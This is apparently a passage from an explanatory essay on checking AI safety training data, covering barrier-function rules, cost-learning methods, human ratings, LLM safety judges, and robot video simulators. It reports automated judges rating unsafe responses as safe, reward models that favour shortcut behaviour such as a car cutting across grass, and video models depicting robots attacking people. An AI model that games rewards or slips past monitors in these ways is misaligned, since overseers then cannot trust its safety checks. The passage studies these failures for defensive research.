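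Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common technique that trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, developers may be able to avoid the effect by training all the weights. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so this explanation is hard to test on the models where the effect was most reliable.

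### Rules written as formulas

The most independent check is a rule that doesn't rely on any model's opinion. Suppose a robot's hand has to stay at least a distance r from a person at position o. A developer can write this as b(x) ≥ 0, where x is the position of the hand and

b(x) = ‖x − o‖² − r².

*SafeDiffuser*, a method by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), builds such rules into the generator. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random points into a path step by step. At each step, the model proposes a change u to each point on the path. SafeDiffuser replaces it with the nearest change that satisfies

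(db/dx) · u + α(b(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If a point is too close to the person, b is negative and the condition forces it to rise. If the point is only just far enough away, the condition limits how fast b can fall. Xiao and colleagues prove that if the condition holds at every step, all the points on the finished path will almost certainly obey the rule.

This is stronger than filtering because it corrects bad paths, so the generator doesn't have to produce a good one by chance. But the proof covers only the points on the planned path. Another controller has to keep the robot safe between those points, and sensors have to locate the person correctly.

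The proof also covers only the rules someone has written down. A robot could always stay a meter away from a child and still leave a pan of hot oil on the edge of the table. Developers could add a rule about hot pans, but they can't write a formula for a danger they haven't thought of. Many rules about conduct, such as respecting someone's privacy, are also hard to write as formulas.

### Learning from recorded harm

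Developers can also learn what is harmful from recordings that include costs, such as a count of collisions. Often the recorded behavior is either fast and reckless or safe and slow. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) train a diffusion model on such recordings to generate short trajectories with a high reward and a cost within a chosen limit. They report that a policy trained on these trajectories earned more reward within the limit than policies from established methods.

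The recorded costs come from the environment, so they are independent of the generator. But a model trained on the recordings predicts the costs of the generated steps. If no recording shows a robot carrying a full glass at speed, its prediction of how much would spill is an extrapolation, and a prediction that is too low would make a reckless trajectory look safe.

Recordings may contain hardly any harm, because people usually step in before an accident. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called PROCO. A language model is given a written description of what is unsafe and writes a program that flags unsafe states. It is instructed to make the program stricter than the description. The researchers then test the program on up to 100 recorded violations, all of which it should flag without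 also flagging too many safe states. If the program fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.

A world model then generates short rollouts from recorded states, and the program flags any violations in them. This helps identify states that are safe now but can only end badly, such as a car moving too fast to stop in time.

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks, using training data with all the violations removed. FISOR, an existing method, stayed within the safety limit on none of the tasks by itself and on 15 with PROCO added. However, part of that safety came from doing much less, and its average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest rewards in the recordings.

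When Xue and colleagues skipped the test against recorded data, the policies were much less safe, so a few real violations can be very useful for checking a language model's idea of danger. But a program that flags all 100 violations could still miss up to about 3% of similar ones, at 95% confidence, and perhaps more if the language model revised it after seeing the results. The test also doesn't cover kinds of violation missing from both the recordings and the written description.

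### What people can judge

People can judge behavior that no agent has carried out if a generator shows it to them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for this called ReQueST. A world model generates trajectories, a person rates them, and a reward model learns from the ratings. An agent acts in the real environment only after this training.

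ReQueST also chooses which trajectories to show. It picks ones whose reward is uncertain, ones unlike anything the person has rated, and ones that the reward model rates very high or very low. The highly rated ones are especially useful, because an agent trained on the reward model would look for them. If one shows a car cutting across the grass to finish a lap, the person can correct the reward model before any agent learns to do the same.

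Reddy and colleagues used simulated raters in simple games, while Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, used human raters and a three-dimensional simulated world. Their agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by ordinary trial and error.

The ratings independently check whether the outcomes shown are acceptable, but not whether the actions would really cause them. A person who watches a generated video of a robot squeezing a glass can decide whether breaking the glass would be acceptable. But if the video wrongly shows the glass staying intact, the person will approve of a grip that breaks real glasses. Rating is therefore most reliable for transcripts of conversations, where the harm is often in the words themselves.

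People can't rate every response, so developers also use human labels to check automated judges. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini both to select training examples and to score the trained models. Two of the researchers labelled 200 responses without seeing GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. It agreed with their final labels on 93% of the responses, more than any of the three other judges they tried. But in 13 of its 14 errors, it rated an unsafe response as safe.

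GPT-4o-mini had called 100 of the 200 responses safe, so 13% of those were unsafe. If the same share of all its safe verdicts were wrong, the harmful-response rate for the best training method would be about 21%, not the 9.9% that GPT-4o-mini reported. The true rate is probably lower than 21%, because the sample included responses from models whose safety training had been removed. Kumar and colleagues consider their reported rates mild underestimates. Either way, 93% agreement is a poor guide to how much harm a judge misses, and GPT-4o-mini could miss the same kinds of harm both when checking the training data and when scoring the trained models.

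Human labels can also mislead if they were collected to answer a different question. In one of the datasets that Kumar and colleagues started with, people had picked the safer of two responses, even when both were harmful. GPT-4o-mini classed 82% of the preferred responses as unsafe. A developer who used the preferred responses as examples of safe behavior would be training a model on many harmful ones.

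### Tests on real records and real robots

Another check is whether lessons from generated examples hold for real behavior. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 transcripts and trained a small language model to tell safe agents from unsafe ones. Its accuracy on R-Judge, a set of labelled records from real agents, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%, so the generator's idea of unsafe behavior evidently had a good deal in common with that of the people who labelled the records.

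This is encouraging, but the model learned to recognize unsafe behavior, which is different from avoiding it. The researchers also didn't compare the generated transcripts with an equal number of real ones. And real records can test a generator only on harm that someone has already noticed and labelled.

*ATBench* also includes 1,000 other generated transcripts for testing judges. The generator plans each hazard before it writes the transcript, so the location of the harm is known in advance, while a judge has to find it. Human reviewers checked all 1,000 transcripts and changed only five of the safe or unsafe labels. As a judge, GPT-5.4 missed 13% of the unsafe transcripts and wrongly flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Planting hazards is an easy way to measure a judge's error rates, but it covers only hazards the generator can come up with.

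Robot developers can compare generated predictions with real trials. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers adapted the video model Veo to follow a robot's commands, then compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks. The simulator correctly predicted which versions would do better, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. The researchers also used it to search for situations in which a policy would behave unsafely.

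This is a sensible division of labor, because the simulator can look for dangerous situations without hurting anyone and real trials can show how far to trust it. But a simulator can rank policies correctly without predicting each accident correctly. *WorldFailBench* found that other models can get the success rate about right and still show the wrong failures.

Video models also generate videos of harmful behavior on request. In *RoboTrustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven video models pictures of real robot scenes with written instructions, including ten that told the robot to damage things and ten that told it to attack people. People scored the videos for safety from 1 to 5, where 5 means the model suppressed the harm.

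| Video model | Damage to surroundings | Attacks on people |
|---|---|---|
| Kling-v2.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Veo-3.1-Fast | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Kling-v2.6 was the best of the seven models at ordinary tasks, and following instructions well made it more dangerous here. In one of its videos, a robot swings a racket at a person.

This is a fault if developers train a robot to copy the video, because the robot may learn to hit people. But if they use a simulator to check a policy, it should show the harm accurately when the policy swings a racket at someone. Softening the blow would hide the danger they are checking for. Developers may therefore need to block harmful videos when generating demonstrations but allow them when simulating a policy.

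GPT-5.4 ranked the video models much as people did but gave higher scores. It agreed with people fairly well on safety and less well on physical details, such as how objects touch and move. It may therefore be good at spotting a robot that attacks someone but worse at spotting one that puts a heavy box where it will fall.

### Too dangerous to try and too novel to judge

Suppose an AI system that helps run a chemical plant faces a combination of faults that has never occurred before. A generator writes a training example in which the system vents one tank into another, and every available judge approves. The plant's written rules limit pressure and temperature but don't cover this mixture. There are no recordings of it, engineers can't tell from the transcript whether the gases would react, and nobody will test it on the plant.

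The optimists' best reply is that hardly any behavior is entirely new. Chemists may know how the two gases react, and a physics simulator can predict the pressure. The model can explain its reasoning in steps that engineers can check individually. The generator may also be more reliable with a written standard to follow than its ordinary behavior suggests, as Claude Sonnet 4 was when it wrote advice for Anthropic's experiment. And the plant's system has to do something, so training it on a good guess may be better than not training it.

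These are good reasons to expect the example to be right more often than not, but they don't show that it is safe. Familiar parts can interact in unfamiliar ways, as they did in Kang and colleagues' tests of new combinations. Anthropic also knew what kind of misconduct it was trying to prevent.

Sceptics can reply that the data are the same whether the mixture is harmless or explosive, so a hundred judges trained on those data add no evidence about which it is. They would instead train the system to stop and call an engineer. This is sound when stopping is safe and an engineer has time to respond. But if a fault has never occurred, nobody has seen what happens when the system stops during it.

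People who hold the middle position would try to make the case easier to check. A chemist can mix a few milliliters of the gases behind a shield, which creates the missing record at a scale where a mistake does little harm. Developers can combine checks that fail for different reasons, such as a simulator, a written rule and a human rating, instead of adding another language model. If no check applies, the middle position requires discarding the example, so people who hold it agree with the sceptics in that case.

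That seems the most defensible answer when a person can take over, because discarding an example then does little harm. It is weaker when a system has to act alone within seconds, since developers must choose some behavior for it and may have nothing better than the generator's guess.

Researchers could use recent accidents to test how well models judge whether an action is safe. They would collect investigations published after the models' training data ended, remove the outcomes, and have several models rate the actions that led to the accidents, mixed in with actions that turned out to be safe. Engineers who didn't know the outcomes would rate the same actions, and the researchers would record whether any rule written beforehand prohibited them. The most important result would be how often the models, engineers, and rules all missed the same accident. If the models missed the same accidents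 but engineers or rules caught them, developers should focus on outside checks. If all three missed the same ones, only small-scale trials could reveal the danger. Researchers should also count false alarms, because a judge that called every action dangerous would catch every accident.
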